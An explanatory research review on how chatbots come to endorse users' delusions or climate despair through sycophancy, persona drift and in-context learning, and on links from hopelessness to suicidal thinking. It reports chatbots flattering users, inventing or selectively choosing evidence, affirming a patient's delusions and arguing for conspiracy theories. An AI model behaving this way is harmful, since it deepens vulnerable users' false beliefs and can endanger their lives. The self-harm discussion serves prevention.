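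Models can rely too heavily on their own earlier replies. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied real conversations and found errors that a model had copied from its earlier messages. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used one statistical method and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that suited only the first, which introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when its previous reply was left out of the context. When the researchers replaced all of a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, the new replies were often as good as those written with the full history, or better. These conversations were about matters such as coding, mathematics and business, so they don't show a model coming to share a user's beliefs.

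Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to the delusion cases in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3 27B a conversation it had not written, in which a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. Gemma answered 77.8 percent of yes-or-no questions about chakras correctly before the conversation and none afterwards. Its accuracy on general science fell only from 99 to 95 percent.

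The change also appeared in Gemma's activations. The researchers had found a direction that separated true answers from false ones, and after the chakra conversation, false answers about chakras scored as truer than correct ones. When they used a script in which two models argue about whether they are conscious, the scores flipped as the speaker changed. The researchers therefore think Gemma was playing a role and are reluctant to call the change a new belief.

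In the study, a science-fiction story had much less effect on the model than a conversation did. A chatbot that writes a story about the last family on Earth may therefore be less affected in its later replies than one that has spent an hour talking as if the end were near. The change was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and slight in a 4-billion-parameter one, so larger models were not more resistant. However, the study covered few conversations, and these were chosen for being dramatic.

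How quickly might such a change happen? Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave small models up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered questions as a particular character would. One of the characters believed that life has no meaning. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way, and summarized the results in a formula:

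log-odds of answering as the character = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of a probability to its complement, so 0 means an even chance. N is the number of earlier exchanges, and b is the model's starting tendency, which is strongly negative for a character that post-training discourages. Because of the exponent, each extra exchange has slightly less effect than the one before. The last term is the effect of steering the model towards the character with strength m. The remaining letters are constants fitted to each case.

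The formula predicts a long period of little change followed by a fairly sudden one. Suppose b is −4, which corresponds to a probability of about 2 percent. Exchanges that add 2 to the total raise the probability to only 12 percent. Another 2 bring it to 50 percent, and 2 more to 88 percent. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with results that the researchers had not used to fit it. But the exchanges were quiz questions with one-word answers that all pointed the same way, while real users also bring up unrelated subjects and sometimes change their minds.

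### How context changes stated positions

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested larger models on realistic tasks. They asked each model for its position on a question, had it take part in a discussion or read a long text, and then asked the question again. They also tested behaviour by giving the model a task in which its choice of tool implied a position. For example, booking a vegan restaurant would imply support for veganism.

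In the debates, two models argued for up to ten rounds, taking opposite sides of moral dilemmas or of whether to answer a risky request. In the reading task, a model read political books and other texts of up to 80,000 words and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. The table shows how often four of the models changed position.

| Model | Stated position after debate | Behaviour after debate | Stated position after reading | Behaviour after reading |
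|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

Grok 4, which took part only in the reading and research tasks, changed its stated position in 27.2 percent of cases after reading. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 with facts, GPT-5 changed its position 72.7 percent of the time, and appeals to empathy worked nearly as well.

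Sycophancy could explain much of the change in the debates, where the model had someone to agree with. It explains the shifts after reading less well, because no user was expressing an opinion. Those shifts were mostly smaller, but the questions also differed from those in the debates, so the difference in size doesn't measure the effect of having a partner.

The models' stated positions mostly changed in the early rounds of persuasion, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversations grew longer. None of these conversations involved a distressed user, but if the same pattern holds for despair, a chatbot might agree early on that it is too late for the climate and only much later advise the user to leave college.

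Geng and colleagues also hid the sentences in the reading material that were most relevant to each question, but this didn't consistently reduce the shift. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed as often with 200 such sentences hidden as with none. The general slant of a long text may matter more than any one argument in it. However, the method for finding relevant sentences compared meanings only roughly and could have missed some.

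A chatbot should be able to change its position in response to a good argument. The change is worrying when the conversation adds no new evidence and the user repeats a fear that only the chatbot's earlier agreement supports.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Sycophancy, persona drift and in-context learning can each lead a chatbot to accept a user's catastrophic belief, but the conversation should develop differently in each case.

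| | Sycophancy | Persona drift | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| When acceptance begins | When the user states the belief | After emotional messages or questions about the chatbot's nature | After enough earlier text supports the belief |
| If the user begins to doubt | The chatbot doubts too | Depends on its new character | It goes on defending the belief for a while |
| If its earlier concessions disappear from the context | Little change | Little change while the user's messages stay emotional | Much less acceptance |
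| On unrelated subjects | Normal, unless the user has an opinion | Unusual tone or claims there too | Mostly normal |
| After a practical request | Still agrees | Returns to its usual character | The belief still shapes its advice |

The known cases suggest more than one mechanism. Eliza's agreement with Pierre fits sycophancy, while another chatbot's dismissal of a user's doubts about AI sentience fits in-context learning better. Llama's claim of a special relationship looks like drift, because the character changed, not only an opinion.

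Persona drift may also be partly in-context learning about who is speaking. After the chakra conversation, Gemma's accuracy on questions about itself, such as whether it was a language model, fell from 90 to 63.3 percent. The transcript had apparently changed both what the model treated as true about chakras and which character it was playing.

An experiment could start from a transcript in which a chatbot has come to treat the climate as lost. Researchers would make a second version by replacing the chatbot's concessions with accurate, equally warm replies. A third version would keep the concessions but turn the user's despairing claims into neutral questions, and a fourth would make both changes. They would run each version through the same model, with and without capping. Each run would end with a question about how much worse 2.5 degrees of warming is than 1.7, an unrelated factual question,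 or a message in which the user wonders whether it is really too late.

Sycophancy would be the more likely explanation if the chatbot's acceptance depended mainly on the user's claims, and in-context learning if it depended mainly on the chatbot's own concessions. Persona drift would predict odd replies even to the unrelated question, and a large improvement with capping.

Capping alone couldn't show whether drift leads a model to accept a user's premise. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the effects of steering and context add together, so pushing a model towards its usual character could cancel the influence of a long transcript even if drift had played no part. Lampinen and colleagues also found that the same steering can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The researchers would therefore need to record the model's position on the axis without capping. If the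 model accepted the user's premise while its position stayed in the normal range, drift would not be needed to explain the acceptance.

Every method in this experiment already exists. Huang and colleagues removed a model's earlier replies, Lampinen and colleagues replayed prewritten conversations, and Lu and colleagues capped activations. Researchers have also studied related questions using Nicholls and colleagues' inserted transcript and a statistical model of Moore and colleagues' logs. But no published study seems to have combined these methods on a conversation about despair.

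## How user and chatbot influence each other

A long conversation can also change the user. If a chatbot's agreement makes a user more certain that it is too late to save the climate, she will write bleaker messages, which become part of the context for the chatbot's next replies. In this feedback loop, the user and chatbot each strengthen the belief the other expresses. Researchers disagree about how much of a user's decline such loops explain, and nearly all their evidence concerns delusions rather than despair about the world.

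### The feedback-loop account

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known account of how user and chatbot influence each other in *Technological folie à deux*. In psychiatry, a *folie à deux* is a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Two of the team are clinicians who had seen chatbots reinforce delusions in a similar way in patients with emerging psychosis or mania.

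People tend to give extra weight to information that supports their beliefs, and they readily attribute understanding and intentions to anything that converses fluently. Chatbots tend to agree with users and adapt to what has been said in the conversation. A suspicious user therefore gets what looks like confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider, although much of it is her own interpretation restated more confidently. She then writes back with more conviction, and the chatbot adapts to that as well.

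To see whether such a loop could occur, Dohnány and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini play both sides of 300 short conversations. Each began with the user saying their team hadn't invited them to lunch the day before and wondering whether this was deliberate. The simulated users varied in how paranoid they were. The chatbot played one of six characters, ranging from one that encouraged paranoia to one that mainly asked questions. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

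A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. The effect was slightly larger from user to chatbot (a coefficient of 0.45) than from chatbot to user (0.37). This shows that two copies of one model can make each other more paranoid, but the team acknowledges that it provides little evidence about human thinking. The researchers also gave the chatbot its character in advance, assuming that a long conversation could produce a similar one.

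### A rational user can be misled too

The loop may not depend on biased human reasoning. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, replaced the human with a mathematical user who revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. She is trying to decide between two answers to a question, one true and one false. The paper's example is whether vaccines are safe, but the question could equally be whether action can still limit climate damage. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

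1. The user states one of the two answers. The surer she is of an answer, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines.
3. The chatbot makes one claim. With probability π it is sycophantic and makes whichever claim best supports the answer she just stated, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise it picks one of the two headlines at random and reports it truthfully.
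4. The user updates her belief as if the chatbot had picked a headline at random.

The update can be written in terms of odds:

new odds of the false answer = old odds × P(claim if the false answer is right) ÷ P(claim if the true answer is right)

In the simulations, each headline had a 3 in 5 chance of supporting the right answer. A headline supporting "it's too late" therefore had a probability of 3/5 if it was too late and 2/5 if it wasn't, so it multiplied the odds of "too late" by 1.5. A hopeful headline divided them by 1.5.

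Suppose the woman who asked about 1.5 degrees starts out undecided, with odds of 1 to 1. Three gloomy claims in a row raise the odds to about 3.4 to 1, or 77 percent. Twelve in a row raise them to 130 to 1, or more than 99 percent. Chandra and colleagues count 99 percent confidence in the false answer as a catastrophic spiral.

Gloomy claims also become more likely as she grows more certain that it's too late. If π is 0.8, the chance that the chatbot's first claim is gloomy is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 48 percent. Once she is 77 percent sure, the chance is 0.8 × 0.77 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 70 percent. The chatbot has no goal of convincing her of anything. If the first few claims had happened to be hopeful, the same process would probably have made her confident of the truth.

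The team simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. The simulated users very rarely became certain of the false answer when the chatbot was never sycophantic. The rate was significantly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and half of the users became certain of the false answer when every reply was.

Stopping the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced the problem but didn't end it, because the chatbot could still choose which true headlines to report. Users also did much better if they knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often it was. But when 10 to 50 percent of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, these informed users still spiralled more often than they would have with an impartial one. Above 50 percent, the flattery was obvious enough for them to discount. They had more trouble with a truthful sycophant than with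 one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

The uninformed user is "ideal" only in that she reasons perfectly about the evidence. She is wrong about how the chatbot selected it, and she hears from nobody else for 100 rounds. In a related mathematical model, from *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), strong enough evidence from outside the conversation can reverse the false belief. A real user may get outside evidence from friends and newspapers, as long as she still pays attention to them.

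*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested a similar mechanism on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, while a chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied more examples. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "each number goes up by two" and then saw 8-10-12 would feel that their guess was confirmed without having learned anything.

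In an experiment with a five-minute number puzzle, 29.5 percent of participants found the rule when the examples were random. Only 5.9 percent found it with the chatbot's default behaviour, which inflated their confidence about as much as a chatbot that the researchers had told to be sycophantic. The puzzle is very different from despair about the planet, but the experiment shows that an ordinary chatbot can make real people more confident without making them more accurate.

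### Four kinds of influence in real conversations

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for a feedback loop between user and chatbot in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues had collected from 19 users. They used a language model to classify whether each message endorsed a delusion. It classified 28.6 percent of the chatbots' messages as doing so, nearly twice the share of the users' messages. The researchers then estimated how each delusional message changed the chance that later messages would also be delusional.

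They distinguished four pathways: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each party's earlier messages to its own later ones. For the chatbot, the model is:

log-odds of a delusional message = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the baseline, z₁ is the accumulated influence of the user's messages, z₂ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's own, and each β sets how strongly that influence counts. The equation for the user has the same form. Each z changes from one message to the next according to a second formula:

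new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u)

u is the number of new delusional messages on that pathway. Each one raises z, which then shrinks by a fixed fraction with each message the influenced party writes. The half-life is the number of those messages it takes for the influence to halve. The two formulas give the effect on the next message shown in the table.

| Pathway | β | Half-life | Effect on the next message (log-odds) | Average accumulated effect (log-odds) |
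|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| User to themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.39 |

A user's delusional message affects the chatbot's next reply only about a third more than the chatbot's own previous delusional message does, and the effect fades much faster. The coefficient of 5.68 overstates the user's influence on the chatbot because the formula shrinks each influence once before it has any effect, and in this case the first shrinkage removes 78 percent of it.

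Together with the baselines, these numbers give probabilities. For a typical participant, the chatbot's α is −2.57, so about 7 percent of its messages would endorse a delusion if no earlier message had done so. The next table shows how this probability changes after a single delusional message if no others follow.

| Chatbot's reply | After one delusional message from the user | After one delusional message of its own |
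|---|---|---|
| Next | 21% | 17% |
| Second | 9% | 14% |
| Third | 8% | 12% |
| Fourth | 7% | 10% |
| Fifth | 7% | 10% |

The more often the chatbot endorses a delusion in a row, the more likely it is to do so again. Leaving aside anything the user writes, the chance that its next message will be delusional is 17 percent after one such message, 42 percent after three in a row and 60 percent after five. This is why the chatbot's influence on itself had the largest accumulated effect in the real logs, nearly tripling the odds of a delusional message on average. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel because it sustains a delusion after a sharp push from the user.

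This fits in-context learning well, but the estimate is probably too high. The statistical model includes a baseline for each person but not for each conversation. If someone discusses recipes in one chat and a theory of machine consciousness in another, the second will have long runs of delusional messages, which the statistical model can attribute only to earlier messages and not to the subject. The language model that marked the messages also processed the three before each one, so it may have marked some as delusional partly because of those earlier messages.

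To test whether the chatbots influenced the users, the researchers fitted a one-way version of the model that left out the chatbot-to-user pathway. They compared the two versions with a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much more probable the observed data are under one model than the other. The log-likelihood was −128,698.67 for the full model and −130,192.91 for the one-way model, and twice the difference is about 2,988. If the chatbots' messages added nothing, a value above about 16 would occur only once in a thousand times, so the one-way model is clearly worse at predicting what users wrote.

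With around 180,000 user messages, though, even a small effect would easily pass this test. A delusional message from the chatbot raises the estimated chance that the user's next message will be delusional from about 5 percent to 8 percent. That effect is modest, but it could add up to a great deal over thousands of messages.

### Simulated users with a comparison group

The 19 logs had no comparison group. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated users based on real Reddit posts, included one. One group of 1,166 people had each posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal. The comparison group posted about everyday subjects such as cooking and engineering, and never in mental health forums. The researchers matched the two groups on how much they posted, their vocabulary and their subjects, which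 left 18,596 people for comparison.

A small version of GPT-5 imitated users, based on five posts by each, in 34-turn conversations with GPT-5, a Llama model or a Qwen model. A classifier then scored each message from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language. In conversations with GPT-5, the score rose by an average of 0.021 per turn for simulated users based on the first group and fell by 0.013 for those based on the comparison group. The pattern was similar with the other two models and held in conversations of 20 and 50 turns.

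In another set of conversations, the researchers gave the chatbot the user's latest score before each reply. The chatbot then replied more cautiously, and with GPT-5 the first group's scores fell by 0.019 per turn instead of rising. This result is better evidence about cause than the comparison between the groups, because only the chatbot's instructions had changed.

The keywords for one theme in these conversations, "Global Issues", included "earth", "warming" and "antarctica". Delusion-related language on this theme also rose in the first group, by 0.008 to 0.011 per turn depending on the model, and stayed almost flat in the comparison group. This is one of the few results that touch on the climate, but the keywords could cover ordinary climate worry, conspiracy theories or both.

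The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. The classifier learned to tell one set of forums from another, so its scores may partly reflect a message's subject rather than how delusional it is. A simulated user modeled on posts that are all about feeling unreal may also keep returning to that subject whatever the chatbot writes, and there was no comparison in which simulated users kept writing without a chatbot. For GPT-5, the scores rose less within every theme than they did overall, which is hard to explain if both figures cover the same conversations.

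### The case that the chatbot is incidental

People with psychosis have long built the technology of their time into their delusions. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) points out that earlier patients believed the radio or television was sending them personal messages. Psychiatrists didn't conclude that broadcasting had made them ill. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (2026) describes recent patients who believe their phones are reading their thoughts. On this view, technology supplies the content of a delusion, and without it the patient would have had a delusion about something else.

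Illness can also lead people to chatbots. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep little, talk a lot and want to explain a grand theory at four in the morning, when only a chatbot is available. As the episode worsens, the messages become longer and stranger, and a sycophantic chatbot agrees with them. The transcript would show heavy use, growing conviction and constant agreement even if the chatbot's replies had not affected the user.

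Other causes are often present. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man whose mania they attribute to substance use, although a chatbot also supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from San Francisco that shows how hard it is to separate these causes. "Ms. A" was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and ADHD but no history of psychosis. After 36 hours without sleep, and while taking a prescribed stimulant, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. The chatbot warned her that it could never replace him. But as she grew more convinced, it also told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're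 at the edge of something." Hours later she was in hospital, where her delusions cleared up within a week with antipsychotic medication.

Three months later, after her doctor had stopped that medication and restarted the stimulant, she slept little while travelling and again believed she was in contact with her brother. She was now using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the delusions came back largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this is evidence that the chatbot's role was coincidental. Even so, having read her earlier chats, they conclude that the chatbot helped her first delusions to form and wasn't merely their subject. The relapse shows that she could become ill with little encouragement once she had already had the delusion, but it doesn't show that the first episode would have happened without the chatbot.

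Carlbring and Andersson also accept that a chatbot, unlike a radio, replies, and so can more easily reinforce a delusion. Hudon and Stip (2025) take a middle position in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*. They hypothesize that chatbots may shape the onset or form of psychosis in people who are already vulnerable, but don't claim to have shown a cause.

Hospital records fit the middle position best. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, the study behind Dolan's report, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) found 28 patients whose notes described chatbot use that worsened psychosis. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had triggered new symptoms in previously healthy people in only three. In six others, the chatbot was the subject of the delusion. But the raters worked from doctors'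 notes, not chat logs, and a doctor meeting a patient for the first time may not know which symptoms began before the chatbot use.

### What it would take to show that a chatbot caused the decline

The claim that a chatbot caused a user's decline combines four premises:

1. The user became more convinced of the belief, or more preoccupied with it, during the conversations.
2. The chatbot endorsed the belief before or while this happened.
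3. Different replies would have left the user less convinced.
4. The stronger belief contributed to the harm that followed.

A full transcript can largely settle the first two premises, but the order of events can still be uncertain, as it is with the Belgian father's belief that AI could rescue the climate. The fourth premise needs evidence from outside the chat, because suicide usually has several causes and a person's reasons may not be the ones they gave a chatbot.

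Most of the dispute is about the third premise, because nobody can observe how the conversation would otherwise have gone. Mehta and colleagues address it using Granger causality. One series of events Granger-causes another if adding the first series' past to the second's improves predictions of the second. A cause that acts over time should normally pass this test, but something that isn't a cause can pass it too.

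Suppose a user already believes that her neighbours are watching her but only hints at it. The language model that marks messages as delusional misses the hint. The chatbot responds to the hint by saying that the neighbours are watching her, and she then writes openly about the surveillance. In the data, her first delusional message comes after the chatbot's. The chatbot's message therefore helps predict hers, even though it didn't change her belief. Marking errors were frequent enough for this to matter. About a third of the user messages that the model marked as delusional were not, according to most human raters, and it missed about a fifth of those that were.

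Sleeplessness, drugs or a developing illness could also raise a user's conviction without appearing in the text, and the chatbot's latest reply may then reflect that rise slightly better than the user's own earlier messages do. The study also didn't examine what happened after the chatbot corrected or refused to endorse a delusion. It compared replies that endorsed a delusion with all other replies, including those on unrelated topics.

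An experiment could answer the question directly, but deliberately encouraging delusions in people would be unethical. Milder experiments make it plausible that sycophantic replies increase conviction. Batista and Griffiths cite work by Rathje and colleagues, in which short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot left people with more extreme and more certain attitudes, and a study by Cheng and colleagues, in which sycophantic replies made people surer they were right in a personal conflict. Participants in both studies also trusted the agreeable chatbots more or rated them more highly. It is much harder to establish how much sycophantic replies increased the conviction of a particular person who was already unwell.

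Existing illness doesn't rule out the third premise either. If the chatbot had replied differently, a vulnerable person's episode might have been milder or shorter, or they might have seen a doctor sooner. If so, the chatbot made the decline worse without being its only cause.

### When the influence runs the other way

Chatbots that can move people towards a delusion should also be able to move them away from one, or at least improve their mood. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared 334 people who talked to GPT-4 with 193 who wrote journal entries. Both groups covered subjects such as gratitude, guilt and depression. On nine of the twelve subjects, people were happier after talking to the chatbot than after journaling, and the difference was largest for the most negative subjects.

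The researchers randomized the topics but apparently not who talked to the chatbot and who wrote in a journal, so this isn't a full randomized trial. However, people's first messages to the chatbot were no different in length or tone from the journal entries, which suggests that the chatbot's replies caused the difference between the groups.

The chatbot's tone partly followed the user's. On a scale from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), its tone was on average about 3.9 plus 0.59 times the user's, so a user at 2 would get replies at about 5. The user and the chatbot influenced each other equally strongly, and on negative subjects the chatbot's last message predicted the user's tone better than the user's own last message did. Dohnány and colleagues found the same kind of two-way influence in their simulation, but here it raised people's mood. The direction of such a loop seems to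 depend on whether the chatbot's replies are slightly more positive or slightly more negative than the messages they answer.

However, a chatbot could briefly improve someone's mood while agreeing that civilization is doomed. Heffner and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed or how long the better mood lasted.

The best evidence that chatbots can change beliefs comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory by addressing that evidence, while a randomly chosen control group discussed an unrelated subject. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20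 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Many of these people held their beliefs firmly, so a well-informed reply can sometimes weaken even a firm belief.

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against it. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference. A later corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies.

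That last result is less reassuring for a user in despair about the climate. A chatbot soon runs out of accurate evidence for a faked alien invasion, but it could choose from many true and frightening findings to argue that the climate is beyond saving. The truthful sycophant in Chandra and colleagues' simulations selected facts in this way.

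## From a hopeless worldview to reasoning about self-harm

*Anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, or call 1813 in Belgium.*

Believing that the world is beyond saving is very different from wanting to die. More than half of the young people in the 2021 climate survey agreed that humanity is doomed, and far fewer are suicidal. But hopelessness, feeling like a burden and rumination all tend to accompany suicidal thoughts, and a long, despairing conversation could plausibly strengthen any of the three. The clinical research on these links did not study chatbot conversations.

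### Hopelessness

Aaron Beck helped make hopelessness central to the study of suicide in the 1970s. His group's ten-year study of patients hospitalized with suicidal thoughts, published in 1985, was one of several that reported 20- to 30-fold increases in suicide risk.

Later research found much weaker effects. Ribeiro, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Depression and hopelessness as risk factors for suicide ideation, attempts and death*, combined 166 papers that had followed people over time. Hopelessness roughly doubled the odds of suicidal thoughts (2.19 times), attempts (1.95) and death (1.98). It was the strongest predictor of death in the analysis, but suicide is rare. About 13 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so a doubled risk would be about 26 in 100,000. The studies followed people for nine years on average, so they are a poor guide to what might happen over one bad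 night.

Even these figures may be too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. *A direct comparison of theory-driven and machine learning prediction of suicide* found that measures based on hopelessness theory predicted suicidal thoughts much better than they predicted attempts or deaths. Correcting for unpublished studies cut the combined odds ratio from 1.83 to 1.05, which is almost no effect, although such corrections are rough when studies differ as much as these did. In *Predicting six month follow‐up of suicidal thoughts and attempts*, a study of 652 young people with anxiety who had come to an emergency department, hopelessness was associated with later suicidal thoughts but not with later attempts once the researchers accounted for depression.

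These studies mostly measure hopelessness about a person's own future. A climate scientist can expect terrible damage and still look forward to her daughter's wedding. In *Hope and Hopelessness*, Huen, Ip and colleagues (2015) surveyed 2,106 people and found that hope and hopelessness are better described as two related things than as opposite ends of one scale, so someone could have a good deal of both. Hope also seems to matter in its own right. *Reasons for living and hope as the protective factors against suicidality* found that Chinese patients with depression had fewer suicidal thoughts if they had more hope and more confidence that they could cope, even after accounting for how depressed they were.

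A chatbot can therefore agree with a user's catastrophic forecast without making the user hopeless in the clinical sense. The user is in more danger when they go from believing that the world has no future to believing that they personally have none.

### Feeling like a burden

*The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide* (Van Orden, Witte and colleagues, 2010), which sets out a theory developed by the psychologist Thomas Joiner, proposes that the most dangerous desire for suicide arises when someone feels they don't belong, believes they are a burden on others, and has lost hope that either will change. The belief about being a burden, called perceived burdensomeness, includes the thought that other people would be better off without you.

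Evidence for this part of the theory is fairly consistent. *Beyond diagnostic categories*, a review of research on university students from 2021 to 2025, found eight studies that linked perceived burdensomeness to suicidal thoughts. The evidence that not belonging is a separate cause is weaker. Several of the same studies found that it was linked to suicidal thoughts through hopelessness. In *Childhood trauma and suicidal behavior risk*, only burdensomeness was still associated with risk when the researchers tested both together.

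The belief that one is a burden can also change. *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?* describes a treatment for hospitalized young people that targeted this belief. Afterwards, they felt like less of a burden and more like they belonged, and they had fewer suicidal thoughts.

Some people in despair about the climate feel that their own existence harms the planet. This sounds like perceived burdensomeness, but research on that concept is mostly about feeling like a burden on family and friends. It is unknown whether guilt about one's carbon emissions carries a similar risk of self-harm.

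### Rumination and suicidal thoughts

*Rumination, Suicidal Ideation, and Suicide Attempts* (Rogers and Joiner, 2017) combined 29 studies and reported results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations.

| | Suicidal thoughts (g) | Suicide attempts (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Rumination overall | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Brooding | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Reflection | 0.38 | 0.09 (not significant) |

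If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.74 means the average person with suicidal thoughts ruminates more than about 77 percent of people without them. The figures for attempts come from only three or four studies each. Rogers and Joiner also warn that those studies measured everything at once, so they can't show whether rumination came before or after the attempt.

A 2025 meta-analysis of 27 studies, *Association between rumination, suicidal ideation and suicide attempts*, found a correlation of 0.30 between rumination and suicidal thoughts in people without a psychiatric disorder. This is equivalent to a g of about 0.63, which broadly agrees with the 2017 result. Among people with mood disorders, the correlation was 0.25 and not statistically significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either no link or a strong one. *Psychological Correlates of Self-Harm Ideation Among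 Depressive Outpatients*, a study of 164 patients, found that rumination was more strongly associated with thoughts of self-harm in patients whose depression was milder, which may help explain the difference.

What a person ruminates about probably matters too. In *Suicide-Specific Rumination Relates to lifetime suicide attempts*, Rogers and Joiner studied people's fixation on their own suicidal thoughts, intentions and plans, which is narrower than dwelling on distress in general. A chatbot that keeps returning to a user's wish to die may therefore be riskier than one that keeps returning to the climate.

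### Climate distress and suicidal thoughts

There is little direct evidence. In *Hope and Fear*, young Californians who felt nervous, depressed or stressed about climate change were more likely to report psychological distress and suicidal thoughts. *Exploring the relationship between eco-anxiety and suicide risk in adolescents* (Lerolle, Micoulaud-Franchi and colleagues, 2025) examined the link in young people with mental health disorders. Both studies collected data at a single point in time, so they can't establish cause.

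An anxious or depressed person is likely to score high on almost any measure of worry, including worry about the climate. *Eco-Anxiety and Mental Health*, an Italian survey of 1,051 people, found that eco-anxiety correlated with general distress (0.57) and with distress from unusual experiences of the kind that can precede psychosis (0.42). Fewer studies follow people over time, but *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites a New Zealand study in which people more concerned about the climate became somewhat more distressed over the following year. That study did not measure suicidal thoughts.

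Climate distress can also go with a sense of purpose. *Scoping review* describes a British study of 539 people aged 16 to 24, in which the more distressed were more likely to feel guilty and powerless, but also to take part in activism and find meaning in it. So the evidence gives no reason to treat climate worry by itself as a warning sign of suicide, and a worried person's conclusions about their own life are more informative.

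### Where the argument fails

Someone who moves from despair about the world to thoughts of dying may never spell out the reasoning. The table below shows the steps it might follow, with the bleak forecast accepted for the sake of argument.

| Step | What is wrong with it, even if the forecast is right |
|---|---|
| The world as we know it is ending. | Granted |
| So nothing anyone does makes a difference. | People who can't prevent a disaster can still change how much others suffer in it. |
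| So my life makes no difference. | This would follow only if a life had to save the world to be worth anything. |
| So my death wouldn't matter. | It would devastate people who would then have to face the same hard future without this person. |
| Or: so my death would help. | If nothing anyone does makes a difference, this wouldn't either. |

Most of the harm comes from the second step, which confuses failing to stop something with having no effect. A nurse on a ward where no patient will recover doesn't conclude that her work is pointless. If food and shelter do become scarce, people will need one another more.

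The last two conclusions also contradict each other, since one assumes that a person's actions have no effect and the other assumes that they have a large one. If someone finds both convincing on the same evening, the forecast is probably not the reason. The belief that others would be better off without them is called perceived burdensomeness, and it is a claim about how particular people feel. Those people can answer it themselves, and they would usually be horrified by it.

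In the Belgian case, the argument for self-harm also relied on the belief that an AI would save humanity in return. In the allegations about Christian Madison, it relied on the belief that she would be resurrected. Accepting that the climate is in terrible trouble doesn't support either belief.

The process is probably less logical than this reconstruction suggests. A person who is already depressed may find the forecast convincing because it matches how they feel, and may construct the argument afterwards. Refuting the argument could then leave the wish to die unchanged. But chatbots communicate through arguments and explanations, so it matters which of these steps the chatbot has endorsed.

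### What a chatbot gives up by agreeing

Suppose the woman who asked about 1.5 degrees writes, late in the conversation, that she no longer sees the point of being here. A chatbot that had agreed only that the forecast is grim could still raise every objection in the table. It could also remind her of what she said about her sister, or ask whether something had happened that day.

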